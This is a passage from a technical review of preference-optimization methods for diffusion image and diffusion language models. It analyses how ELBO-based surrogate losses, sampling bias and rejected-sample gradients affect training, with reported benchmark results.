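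Another test trained ordinary Diffusion-DPO without the weights, using only timesteps 400 to 700. Scores were higher and more stable than with all timesteps, but training took longer and the model eventually collapsed. The noisy images still came from the noising process, so the improvement must come from the choice of timesteps. Part of SDPO's advantage may come from the same effect. In the *Linear-DPO* and video experiments, changing the timestep weighting also changed the results, although the path stayed the same.

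### How much a better path contributes

The inversion methods provide the most direct evidence, but their results differ. Inversion-DPO, SmPO and InPO all trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same Pick-a-Pic pairs and took noisy images from DDIM inversion. Inversion-DPO with one timestep matched Diffusion-DPO's PickScore, while SmPO's inversion stage scored 0.0043 higher than Diffusion-DPO and InPO, trained from the original model, scored 0.0049 higher. If the path were the main cause, the gains should be similar. The large spread suggests that the loss, the starting model and the training schedule matter more, although the sets of test prompts may also differ.

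D3PO's result on Stable Diffusion XL supports the same conclusion. D3PO has the most faithful paths of any method here, yet in the Inversion-DPO comparison its PickScore was no higher than the original model's. This is weak evidence, because D3PO's performance depends heavily on how many new images and labels it receives.

SDPO reports an experiment that could be adapted to settle the question. In each of 10 rounds, the current model generated videos for 3,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and training continued on the new pairs. Diffusion-DPO still deteriorated despite the new samples. To adapt the experiment, one copy of the model could train on the stored paths and another on the same videos with random noise added. Both would use the same labels, timesteps, loss and number of updates. Any difference between the two would then come from the path, apart from the extra variance of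 using a single stored path for each video.

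## What happens to preferred and rejected images during training

The surrogate margin depends only on the difference between two changes in denoising error, so it can grow while the network gets worse at denoising both images. *FlowCPO* (2026) writes the margin as a loser term minus a winner term, so adding the same amount to both terms leaves the loss unchanged.

The worked pair from the derivation had a loss of 0.16. Suppose training instead raises the winner's error from 0.1004 to 0.1010 and the loser's from 0.1200 to 0.1216. At the same scale, the margin is 2.5 and the loss is 0.08, half the earlier loss, even though the network denoises the preferred image worse than it did before training.

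### Both errors rise in practice

*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the errors on preferred and rejected images separately while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps. Both errors rose relative to the reference model while the margin kept widening. In longer runs, PickScore and HPS improved early, then leveled off or declined, and the images became oversaturated and showed texture artifacts.

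A first-order calculation explains how this happens. Let $a$ be the gradient of the winner's error with respect to the network's parameters and $b$ the gradient of the loser's. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta(a - b)$, which changes the errors by about

$$\text{winner: } -\eta\,(\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b), \qquad \text{loser: } \eta\,(\|b\|^2 - a \cdot b).$$

The change in the winner's error minus the change in the loser's is $-\eta\|a-b\|^2$, so the margin always improves. But the winner's error rises whenever $a \cdot b$ exceeds $\|a\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's to be longer. For example, if $\|a\| = 1$, $\|b\| = 2$ and $a \cdot b = 1.6$, the winner's error rises by $0.6\eta$ and the loser's by $2.4\eta$.

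Training tends to create this condition. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so raising the loser's error also tends to lengthen $b$. The loser's error can grow without limit, while the winner's can't fall below zero.

### What ordinary DPO shares

Language models show a similar pattern even though their log-probabilities are exact. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer toward zero. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) summarizes earlier work finding that the preferred answer is especially likely to lose probability when the two answers are similar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested single training steps on single pairs. Each step raised the preferred answer's probability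 and lowered the rejected one's, but also raised the probability of answers with a similar meaning. The paper suggests that such spillover between examples could explain why preferred answers lose probability over a full training run.

It can be correct for a preferred image's probability to fall during training. At the DPO optimum, an image's log ratio to the reference is $r/\beta - \log Z$, which is negative for any image whose reward $r$ is below $\beta \log Z$. If both images in a pair are below that threshold, the ideal model makes both less likely than the reference model does.

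This exception probably doesn't apply to the result on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Supervised fine-tuning on the Pick-a-Pic winners improves that model considerably, so many of the winners are probably better than what the original model produces.

### What the denoising errors add

A diffusion model's denoising error on preferred images can rise because those images have become less probable or because the gap between their log-probability and the evidence lower bound (ELBO) has widened. Fu and colleagues' curves don't show which happened. The denoising errors they plot also lack the ELBO's timestep weights.

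When a language model makes two answers less likely, it must make others more likely, but a diffusion model can get worse at denoising every image.

Adding noise also makes the preferred and rejected images more alike. At high noise levels they look nearly the same, so their gradients should point in similar directions even if the original images look very different.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, showed how far a model can drift from valid outputs when training subtracts the rejected sample's error. They trained a small flow-matching model to generate points on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions and the dip between them as the rejected one. They then applied the flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO and counted a point as valid if it was within 0.15 of the surface.

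| Training | In a preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Preference loss, $\beta = 1$ | 92.0% | 0% |
| Preference loss, $\beta = 10$ | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| Preference loss, $\beta = 100$ | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| Preference loss, $\beta = 1$, plus the winner's error | 91.7% | 88.5% |

The DPO optimum reweights the reference model, so it can't produce points that the reference never produces. With $\beta = 1$, however, almost all of the trained model's outputs were such points. Adding the ordinary training error on the preferred sample to the loss largely fixed this. The experiment did not include DPO with exact probabilities, which also has little direct control over outputs absent from the training pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the surrogate.

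Their experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gave a less clear result. The training pairs rewarded correctly rendered text, and the outcome depended on the strength of guidance, a sampling technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two outputs. At a strength of 4.5, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.70, but HPSv3 fell from 8.68 to 6.83, and the score on a test of whether images match the prompt's description of objects fell from 0.63 to 0.46. At 2.0, text accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.93 and HPSv3 rose from 5.38 to 7.18, while the object score fell only from 0.53 to 0.49.

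### Reducing the influence of the loser

Fu and colleagues' remedy, which is unrelated to the SDPO method for video, multiplies the loser's gradient by

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1, where $g^w$ and $g^l$ are the network's error vectors on the two images. If the product $g^w \cdot g^l$ is zero or negative, $\lambda$ is 1. With parameter gradients in place of the error vectors, this rule would guarantee, to first order, that a step does not raise the winner's error. The error vectors are a cheaper substitute, and the constant $\mu$ provides a safety margin.

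Under this rule, the error on preferred images fell early and stayed low. The error on rejected images also fell, but more slowly, so the margin between them widened. The table shows scores on the HPS prompt set.

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPS | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 0.2290 | 0.2900 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.2228 | 0.2883 |
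| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.2288 | 0.2927 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.2308 | 0.2938 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard mostly matches fine-tuning on the winners alone. This is unsurprising because Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 for that model, which leaves the loser's gradient with a tenth of its normal weight when the two error vectors are alike. On SDXL, fine-tuning makes the model worse and the safeguarded version is the best of the four, so the losers do contribute something there.

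Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple*, connected blurry images with a fall in the probability of preferred images. To strengthen guidance, they trained one network on the recorded preferences when it received the prompt and on reversed preferences when it did not. During training, the images lost contrast and fine detail, and the estimated probability of the preferred images fell. They attribute this to DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both preferred and rejected images, and to conflicting updates from the two sets of labels. The blur is therefore specific to this variant and is not evidence that plain Diffusion-DPO blurs images. The probability estimate is also rough. It exponentiates the change in denoising error at single timesteps, and the printed formula has the wrong sign, so worse denoising would count as higher probability.

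Their remedy adapts bounded DPO, which Cho and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025. It replaces the loser's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w)} - \log\frac{\lambda\, p_\theta(x^l) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{ref}}(x^l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed mixing constant, which the paper sets to 0.9. The loser's term therefore can't fall below $\log 0.1$, or −2.30, however unlikely the loser becomes. At that limit, only raising the winner's probability can increase the margin.

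In the diffusion version, the loser's error difference $d^l$ becomes $-\log(\lambda e^{-d^l} + 1 - \lambda)$, which cannot exceed 2.30 when $\lambda = 0.9$. Whether this limit has any effect depends on the units of the error. The scale for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 2,000, which suggests that the errors are averaged and that their differences are around 0.001. For such small values, the new expression is almost exactly $0.9\,d^l$, and the limit is thousands of times too large to matter. If the code uses averaged errors without the factor $T$ and the timestep weight, the method only reduces the loser's gradient by about 10 percent.

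The results for bounded DPO on its own fit this reading. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a PickScore (multiplied by 100) of 21.15 with bounded DPO and 21.01 with Diffusion-DPO, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.10. SDXL scored 22.36 with bounded DPO and 22.59 with Diffusion-DPO. In the double-labeled variant, where each image is a winner under one set of labels and a loser under the other, bounded DPO prevented the blur and reached 22.24 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two updates from each image partly cancel, so slightly weakening the push against losers may be enough to leave a net improvement in denoising.

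### Labels for noisy images

People label finished images, but the training loss compares noisy versions. In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a label may not hold for the noisy versions. The value of a noisy image is the average reward of all the finished images the model could make from it, and one finished image is weak evidence of that average. They estimate the value by scoring the network's prediction of the clean image, and they show pairs whose noisy versions rank in the opposite order to the finished images. They do not report how often this happens.

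Their analysis uses D3PO, but the point also applies to Diffusion-DPO, where Jensen's inequality turns each timestep into a separate comparison.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, go a step further with a method called RDPO. They say that the expected final reward measures everything that has happened up to a given step, so using it to judge that step alone is biased. Their corrected reward is the change in expected reward that one step produces:

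$$r_t^* = r\big(c, \hat x_0(x_t)\big) - r\big(c, \hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big).$$

The formula as printed has the wrong sign, since it is positive when the step makes the predicted image worse. More importantly, RDPO draws both candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from the same $x_t$, so subtracting the score of $x_t$ can't change which candidate ranks higher. The expected reward is therefore not biased for ranking them.

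Wu and colleagues nevertheless report gains from the corrected reward. When they drew 32 candidates at every step and kept the best, the final images had an average aesthetic score of 6.40, compared with 6.17 for the earlier reward. The implementation must therefore compute something other than a difference from the shared starting point, perhaps by evaluating one step further ahead.

### Rejected images that become more likely

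The second part of RDPO addresses what seems to be the opposite of what Fu and colleagues observed. While training with D3PO, Wu and colleagues found that the log ratio of the rejected samples, $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, kept rising. They warn that this could make a model more likely to produce distorted or violent content.

Both observations are compatible with the loss, which constrains only the difference between winner and loser. The source of the images can also explain why the directions differ. D3PO trains on images it generates, and for images drawn from a model, the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ is the KL divergence from the reference, which grows as the model moves away. The average over winners and losers together must therefore rise, and the losers can rise with it even when training works as intended. This does not apply to Diffusion-DPO, which trains on a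 fixed dataset. Wu and colleagues measured the effect only for D3PO, so their result is not evidence about rejected images in Diffusion-DPO.

To hold the losers down, they add a penalty to the margin:

$$\Psi = \min\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x_t)}\right).$$

The penalty term is zero when the rejected image is no more likely under the trained model than under the reference, and negative otherwise. The printed loss subtracts 100 times this term from the margin, which would reward the model for making rejected images more likely. The loss has to add the term instead for the penalty to work as intended.

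On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts about animals, the penalty raised D3PO's aesthetic score from 6.46 to 7.33 and its ImageReward from 0.95 to 1.14. The full RDPO method reached 7.80 and 1.48, compared with 5.79 and 0.65 for the original model. Each score came from the same network that supplied the training labels, so these numbers mainly measure how well a method optimizes its own target. Unfamiliar prompts give a more informative test. After training on animals, D3PO scored 5.20 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, slightly below the original model's 5.28, while RDPO scored 5.77.

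D3PO also collapsed when Wu and colleagues tripled the number of training samples, but RDPO did not. A penalty on the rejected images' log ratio limits how far the model can drift from the reference, which could explain RDPO's stability even if the content of those images plays no special role. None of Wu and colleagues' score tables include Diffusion-DPO.

### DSPO and the pretraining objective

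Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025) object in *DSPO* to adapting a language-model loss at all. Diffusion models learn by score matching, since predicting the noise is equivalent to learning the score. Zhu and colleagues argue that preference training should keep this objective and change only its target.

Their target is the score of images that people prefer. By Bayes' rule, it is the ordinary score plus a correction:

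$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) + \gamma\, \nabla_{x_t} \log \sigma(u), \qquad u = r(c, x_t) - r(c, x_t^l),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the preference term. The gradient of $\log \sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(-u)$ times the gradient of the reward. As in DPO, the reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio of the trained model to the reference, here for a single reverse step. The gradient of this log ratio is proportional to the difference between the two networks' predictions. Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and drop the timestep factors, which leaves

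$$\big\|\, \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon - k\,(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}) \,\big\|^2, \qquad k = \beta\, \sigma(-u),$$

with all predictions made on the noisy winner. The loser affects only the weight $k$.

If $k$ is held fixed, the best prediction is $\epsilon_{\text{ref}} + (\bar\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})/(1-k)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the target of supervised fine-tuning on winners. DSPO thus overshoots that target, moving twice as far from the reference as fine-tuning would at $k = 0.5$. It overshoots less on pairs the model already ranks correctly. $k$ must stay below 1, because above 1 the prediction moves away from the winners.

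DSPO still relies on the approximations in Diffusion-DPO. The reward inside $k$ still consists of denoising errors on images from the noising process, without their timestep weights. A theorem in the paper shows that the gradient matches the reinforcement learning gradient under certain conditions. One of these conditions is that the model generates the images during training, but the experiments used a fixed dataset.

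The next table gives win rates against the original model on Pick-a-Pic prompts, in percent, as judged by scoring networks.

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPS | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPS | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | 70.2 | 84.2 | 76.4 | 20.8 | 40.6 | 34.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.6 | 70.2 | 63.6 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 65.2 |
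| DSPO | 73.6 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 74.0 | 80.0 | 68.6 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSPO clearly beats Diffusion-DPO on two of these three scores but is only slightly ahead of fine-tuning. In Fu and colleagues' evaluation, DSPO and fine-tuning were practically tied, with a PickScore of 0.2168 for both and HPS scores of 0.2837 and 0.2838.

SDXL is a better test of the argument about pretraining, and the results count against it. Supervised fine-tuning uses exactly the pretraining objective, yet it made SDXL much worse, while Diffusion-DPO improved it. Zhu and colleagues explain that the Pick-a-Pic images are worse than SDXL's own, so for SDXL they replaced the score of the training images with that of the reference model. With only that change, the loss in the formula above would already be zero when training starts, so the SDXL version needs another source of training signal.

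The quality of the data also helps explain why fine-tuning beats Diffusion-DPO on one model and loses on the other. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the preferred images, which helps if they are better than the model's own outputs and harms it if they are worse. A comparison between two images can still show the stronger model how to improve, even when neither image is worth copying.

### What better images show about the approximations

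People usually answer objections like these by saying that Diffusion-DPO works. In their survey of alignment methods, Liu and colleagues call it a simple and effective baseline. In Fu and colleagues' tests, its images scored higher than those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 67 percent of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores.

These judgments come from neural networks, not people, though several of the networks were trained to predict human choices. In comparisons with newer methods, the human evidence is indirect and less favorable to Diffusion-DPO. In the Inversion-DPO user study, Diffusion-DPO did worse against Inversion-DPO than the original SDXL did.

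A clear human preference for Diffusion-DPO's images would be weak evidence that the surrogate margin is accurate. Every margin is zero when training starts, so the first updates lower the denoising errors on preferred images and raise them on rejected ones, which can improve a model whether or not the later margins match the true ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning on preferred images alone does better on most scores, so the gains there don't show that the comparison matters. The gains on SDXL do show that the model learns something useful from the rejected images.

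Studies conflict on the more direct question of whether the trained network's denoising errors rank images correctly. In Kang and colleagues' test, the released Diffusion-DPO model did no better than chance. Tee and colleagues tested a Diffusion-DPO model without the prompt and found that it agreed with reversed labels 32 percent of the time, which implies about 68 percent agreement with the real ones. In Fu and colleagues' longer runs, the margin kept improving after the images had stopped getting better, which is harder to reconcile with an accurate margin. But ordinary DPO can also over-optimize, so this result doesn't isolate the error from the approximations.

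## The same approximation in diffusion language models and reinforcement learning

Diffusion language models, like diffusion image generators, have log-probabilities that are impractical to compute, so preference training and reinforcement learning use the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead. The error from this substitution is easier to study in text, because a very short text can be reached by few enough paths to list them all.

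### Masked diffusion

In a masked diffusion model, the noising process hides tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. At noise level $t$, between 0 and 1, it replaces each token of an answer $y$ with a mask symbol with probability $t$, independently of the others. A network sees the prompt and the remaining tokens and predicts the hidden ones. Generation starts from an answer made up entirely of masks and fills it in step by step. The ELBO is a weighted average of the network's log-probabilities for the hidden tokens:

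$$\text{ELBO}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\Big[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \text{ masked}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_t, c)\Big].$$

With many small steps, the model fills in one token at a time in random order, so a path is an order. Each order gives the answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities the network gives the answer's tokens as it fills them in. The answer's true probability is the average of these products over all orders, while the ELBO is the average of their logarithms. The ELBO gap is zero only if every order gives the same product. For a two-token answer, which has two orders, products of 0.16 and 0.04 give a probability of 0.10 and a gap of 0.22, as in the earlier two-path example.

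In practice, these models usually fill in their most confident predictions first, often several tokens at a time. So even a tight ELBO gives an answer's log-probability under random-order generation, not under the procedure used to produce it.

### Bias from sampling the ELBO

*LLaDA 1.5* applies DPO to LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters. It replaces the four log-probabilities with ELBOs and estimates each from $n$ random draws of a noise level and a masked answer. Let $\hat s$ be the resulting margin, including the factor $\beta$. The theorem compares the sampled loss with the loss that exact ELBOs would give:

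$$|\text{bias of the loss}| \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big], \qquad \text{added variance per pair} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big].$$

The outer averages are over preference pairs. The proof relies on the bounded slope of the logistic loss. This bias is the Jensen gap, and the earlier bound of one eighth of the variance is tighter when the variance is below 64.

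The theorem does not cover the ELBO gap. *LLaDA 1.5* treats this gap as negligible for a well-trained model with very small steps, and adds that the symmetry of the DPO loss reduces its effect. Small steps alone don't eliminate the gap, because the model can still assign the same text different probabilities under different unmasking orders. Preference training can increase these differences. As with images, the symmetry helps only if the gaps for the preferred and rejected responses change by similar amounts.

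Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), the training method in *LLaDA 1.5*, lowers the variance of the margin in three ways:

- It takes more draws per answer, eight by default.
- It gives every draw its own noise level instead of masking the answer several times at one level.
- It uses the same draws for the trained and the reference model, so that errors common to both cancel.

The table shows what each measure contributes. "Gradient variance" is the part of the variance that comes from the draws. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and Arena-Hard contains open-ended requests.

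| Draws per answer | Shared with reference | Margin variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 at one noise level | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 at four noise levels | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 at eight noise levels | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
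| 4 at four noise levels | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Training with one draw improved the GSM8K score about a third as much as training with eight, and it left the model slightly worse than before on three of the nine benchmarks. Using eight draws instead of one cut the margin variance by a factor of 44, although the theory predicts a factor of only eight. Each setting produced a different trained model, which may explain the additional reduction.

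The last row shows that margin variance is a poor predictor of the quality of the result. Without shared draws, the margin variance is about a thousand times larger, yet GSM8K drops by less than one point and Arena-Hard reaches its highest score. The sigmoid limits the weight of any single draw, so the gradient variance rises only fourfold. Lower bias is only part of the gain from more draws, because eight draws also take about eight times the computation and give the network more signal per update.

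### Unpaired labels

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, extended the approach to answers that people have labeled good or bad one at a time. Their method, ELBO-KTO, builds on Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs no pairs. Let $\hat r$ be an answer's estimated ELBO gain over the reference, $\hat b$ the average gain in the training batch, and $s$ either +1 for a good answer or −1 for a bad one. The loss is

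$$\lambda_s\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta s\,[\hat r - \hat b])\big),$$

where $\lambda_s$ sets the relative weight of good and bad answers. If $\lambda$ is the larger of the two weights, the bias from sampling is at most $\lambda\beta/4$ times the average of $\sqrt{\Psi}$, where $\Psi$ is the batch's average variance of $\hat r - \hat b$.

As in VRPO, the sampled loss is compared with one that uses exact ELBOs, not exact log-probabilities. VRPO's logistic loss is convex, so noise can only raise its average. The loss here is convex for answers on the correct side of the batch average but concave for the others. Noise therefore raises the loss on some answers and lowers it on others, so the sampled loss is not an upper bound even on the loss with exact ELBOs.

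Subtracting the batch average cancels any change in the ELBO gap that all answers share, much as taking the difference within a pair does. In three comparisons, the subtraction raised the win rate by 5 to 9 percentage points. Jindal and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance and to keeping the sigmoid out of its flat regions.

A language model judge preferred ELBO-KTO's answers to those of the original LLaDA 65.9 percent of the time on one dataset and 62.3 percent on another. The released LLaDA 1.5 model won 57.2 and 60.3 percent against the same opponent, but it had trained on different data. These results show that ELBO margins give a useful training signal, but not how accurate the margins are.

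### Why a lower bound is a poor thing to push down

Drawing more samples does not reduce the ELBO gap. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) addresses the gap in reinforcement learning, where the model generates a group of answers to each prompt. Training raises the log-probability of answers whose reward is above the group's average and lowers it for the rest. The ELBO can safely replace the log-probability for the above-average answers but not for the rest, which have the same problem as the losing image in DPO.

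Suppose both orders of a two-token answer have a product of 0.4, so the ELBO and the log-probability are both −0.92. Training then reduces one product to 0.0001 and leaves the other unchanged. The ELBO falls to −5.06, but the log-probability falls only to −1.61, because the model can still generate the answer in the other order. Reducing the first product further would lower the ELBO without limit but barely change the log-probability.

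Wang and colleagues use a two-token model to show why gradient descent tends to produce this outcome. Let $a$ be the network's probability for the correct first token when the second is visible, and $b$ its probability when both are hidden. The first token's contribution to the ELBO is $\frac{1}{2}(\log a + \log b)$, whose derivatives are $1/(2a)$ and $1/(2b)$. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the derivatives are 0.56 and 5, so training mostly reduces $b$, which is already small.

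An upper bound would behave better. For any exponent $k \ge 1$, with $z$ standing for the noisy versions of the answer,

$$\log p_\theta(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k} \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_\theta(y, z)}{q(z \mid y)}\right)^{k}\right].$$

At $k = 1$ this is an equality, but estimating it requires an average over complete paths, with the enormous variance described earlier. SPG instead uses a sum over tokens that needs only single noise levels:

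$$U_k(y) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\Big[\tfrac{1}{t}\, \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ masked}]\; p_\theta(y_i \mid y_t, c)^{k}\Big].$$

In the two-token model, the first token now contributes $\frac{1}{k}\log\frac{a^k + b^k}{2}$. With $k = 2$, the derivative is 1.10 with respect to $a$ and 0.12 with respect to $b$, so training reduces the larger probability first.

The theorem behind $U_k$ proves that $U_k$ alone is an upper bound only when $k$ is at least the number of tokens. For smaller $k$, the bound also includes a constant, which does not affect the gradient because it does not depend on $\theta$. For 256 tokens, 128 equal steps and $k = 1.5$, this constant is about 212,000, whereas the log-probability of a text never exceeds zero. The constant is infinite in the limit of infinitely many steps, which the practical formula uses.

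Without the constant, $U_k$ can fall below the log-probability. Suppose that, for a two-token answer, the network gives the correct first token a probability of 0.1 when both tokens are hidden and 0.9 when the second is revealed. It gives the correct second token a probability of 0.9 when both are hidden and 0.1 when the first is revealed. The product of the probabilities is 0.01 if the first token is revealed first and 0.81 if the second is, so the answer's true probability is their average, 0.41. $U_1$ is the logarithm of 0.25, which is too low. With $k = 2$, the number of tokens, the formula gives exactly 0.41. The experiments used exponents between 1 and 2 for answers of 256 tokens, so the argument for using $U_k$ there depends on its gradient, not on a useful bound.

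Wang and colleagues also found that $U_k$ is unstable when estimated from few draws, and they got the best results from an equal mixture of $U_k$ and the ELBO. The table compares ways of handling below-average answers. MATH500 contains competition math problems, Countdown problems require an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and the Sudoku puzzles are four by four. Each figure is an average over three answer lengths.

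| Below-average answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| $U_k$ | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Learning from bad answers improves accuracy substantially, and most of the gain appears even with the ELBO. The mixture adds 1 to 7.6 points. At an answer length of 256, SPG beat the best earlier method by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH500, 18 on Countdown and 27 on Sudoku. Wang and colleagues selected $k$ and the checkpoints by test accuracy, so the absolute scores are somewhat inflated.

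On Countdown, the choice of noisy versions mattered more than the choice of bound. LLaDA generates answers in blocks, from left to right. Masking tokens in the same way during training, with earlier blocks visible and later ones hidden, raised accuracy from 62.8 to 69.9 percent with the mixture and from 45.4 to 69.3 percent with $U_k$ alone. On MATH500, accuracy rose by 1.5 points with the mixture and did not improve with $U_k$ alone. The Countdown result is stronger evidence for realistic paths than the image experiments with inversion, perhaps because random masking produces partial texts that never occur during generation.

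### Drifting away from the bound

*DiPOD* describes how the error grows during reinforcement learning. After ordinary training, the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability should be small. Its gradient should be small too, because the gap is never negative and so has zero gradient wherever it reaches zero. The first updates then go in nearly the right direction. As updates on bad answers widen the gap, the ELBO's gradient moves away from that of the log-probability, and later updates can widen the gap further.

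A model with two tokens and a two-letter alphabet is small enough that one can compute the log-probability, the ELBO and the gap between them exactly at every training step. The gap grew substantially under flow policy optimization (FPO), which uses the ELBO for all answers. It grew less under SPG but was still considerable.

The proposed remedy alternates reward updates with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers with the ordinary ELBO objective. Ideally, self-distillation closes the gap without changing which answers the model produces. If it always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible ELBO, sufficiently small reward updates improve the expected reward until its gradient is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The practical version instead adds 0.05 times the ELBO gradient for every generated answer to the reward update, regardless of the answer's reward.

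The next table shows accuracy at an answer length of 256, without examples in the prompt.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO with ELBO term | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| SPG with ELBO term | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

The gains on the two puzzles are very large, but they do not prove that a growing gap caused the earlier failures. Nobody measured the gap in the large model, and the gains have another possible explanation. FPO multiplies the ELBO gradient of each answer by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the group average. Adding 0.05 times the same gradient is, apart from clipping, equivalent to raising every advantage by 0.05, which weakens the push against bad answers. That could stabilize training for the same reason that shrinking the loser's gradient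 does in image models. But when Wang and colleagues removed the push entirely, by shifting all advantages until none was negative, accuracy on Countdown was only 25 to 32 percent.

Results also vary a lot between runs. *DiPOD* notes large differences between random seeds, and its run of SPG reached 52 percent on Countdown, compared with 70.7 percent in the SPG paper at the same answer length.

### A study that favors the ELBO for images

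Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these criticisms in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards and varied the loss, the estimate of the log-probability and the sampler. They concluded that using an ELBO-based estimate matters most and that the choice of loss matters little.

The alternative is a path-based estimate, which adds up the log-densities of the reverse steps the model took. Like D3PO, it requires a random sampler and a stored path. An ELBO-based estimate needs only the finished image, so it works with any sampler.

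The main reward was GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. The results with a plain policy-gradient loss were as follows.

| Estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Random | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.83 |
| Path | Random, with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 1.15 |
| ELBO-based | Random | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.75 |
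| ELBO-based | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.77 | 1.19 |

The ELBO-based estimate has no clear advantage in final quality when both methods use the same random sampler and no guidance, but it trains faster. Reaching a GenEval score of 0.95 took about 90 GPU hours with an ELBO-based estimate, a deterministic sampler and one of the study's new losses. Path-based training with the plain loss took about 750 hours, and Flow-GRPO, an established path-based method, took 423 hours.

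Part of this speedup comes from taking fewer sampling steps, with 10 per image for the deterministic sampler and 40 for the random one. With the random sampler, the ELBO-based method was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. But it took four times as many sampling steps per image as Flow-GRPO, and was still faster because it needed far fewer prompts. The ELBO-based estimate therefore also seems to provide a better signal per image.

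An estimate can provide a better signal without being a more accurate log-probability. For images freshly sampled from the current model, the gradient of a path's log-probability, averaged over the paths that lead to an image, is exactly the gradient of the image's log-probability. The path-based estimate is therefore unbiased at the first update after sampling, but it is noisy because it uses a single path. Even if the ELBO's gradient is biased, it can be more useful if it is less noisy. The study did not measure the bias or noise of either gradient.

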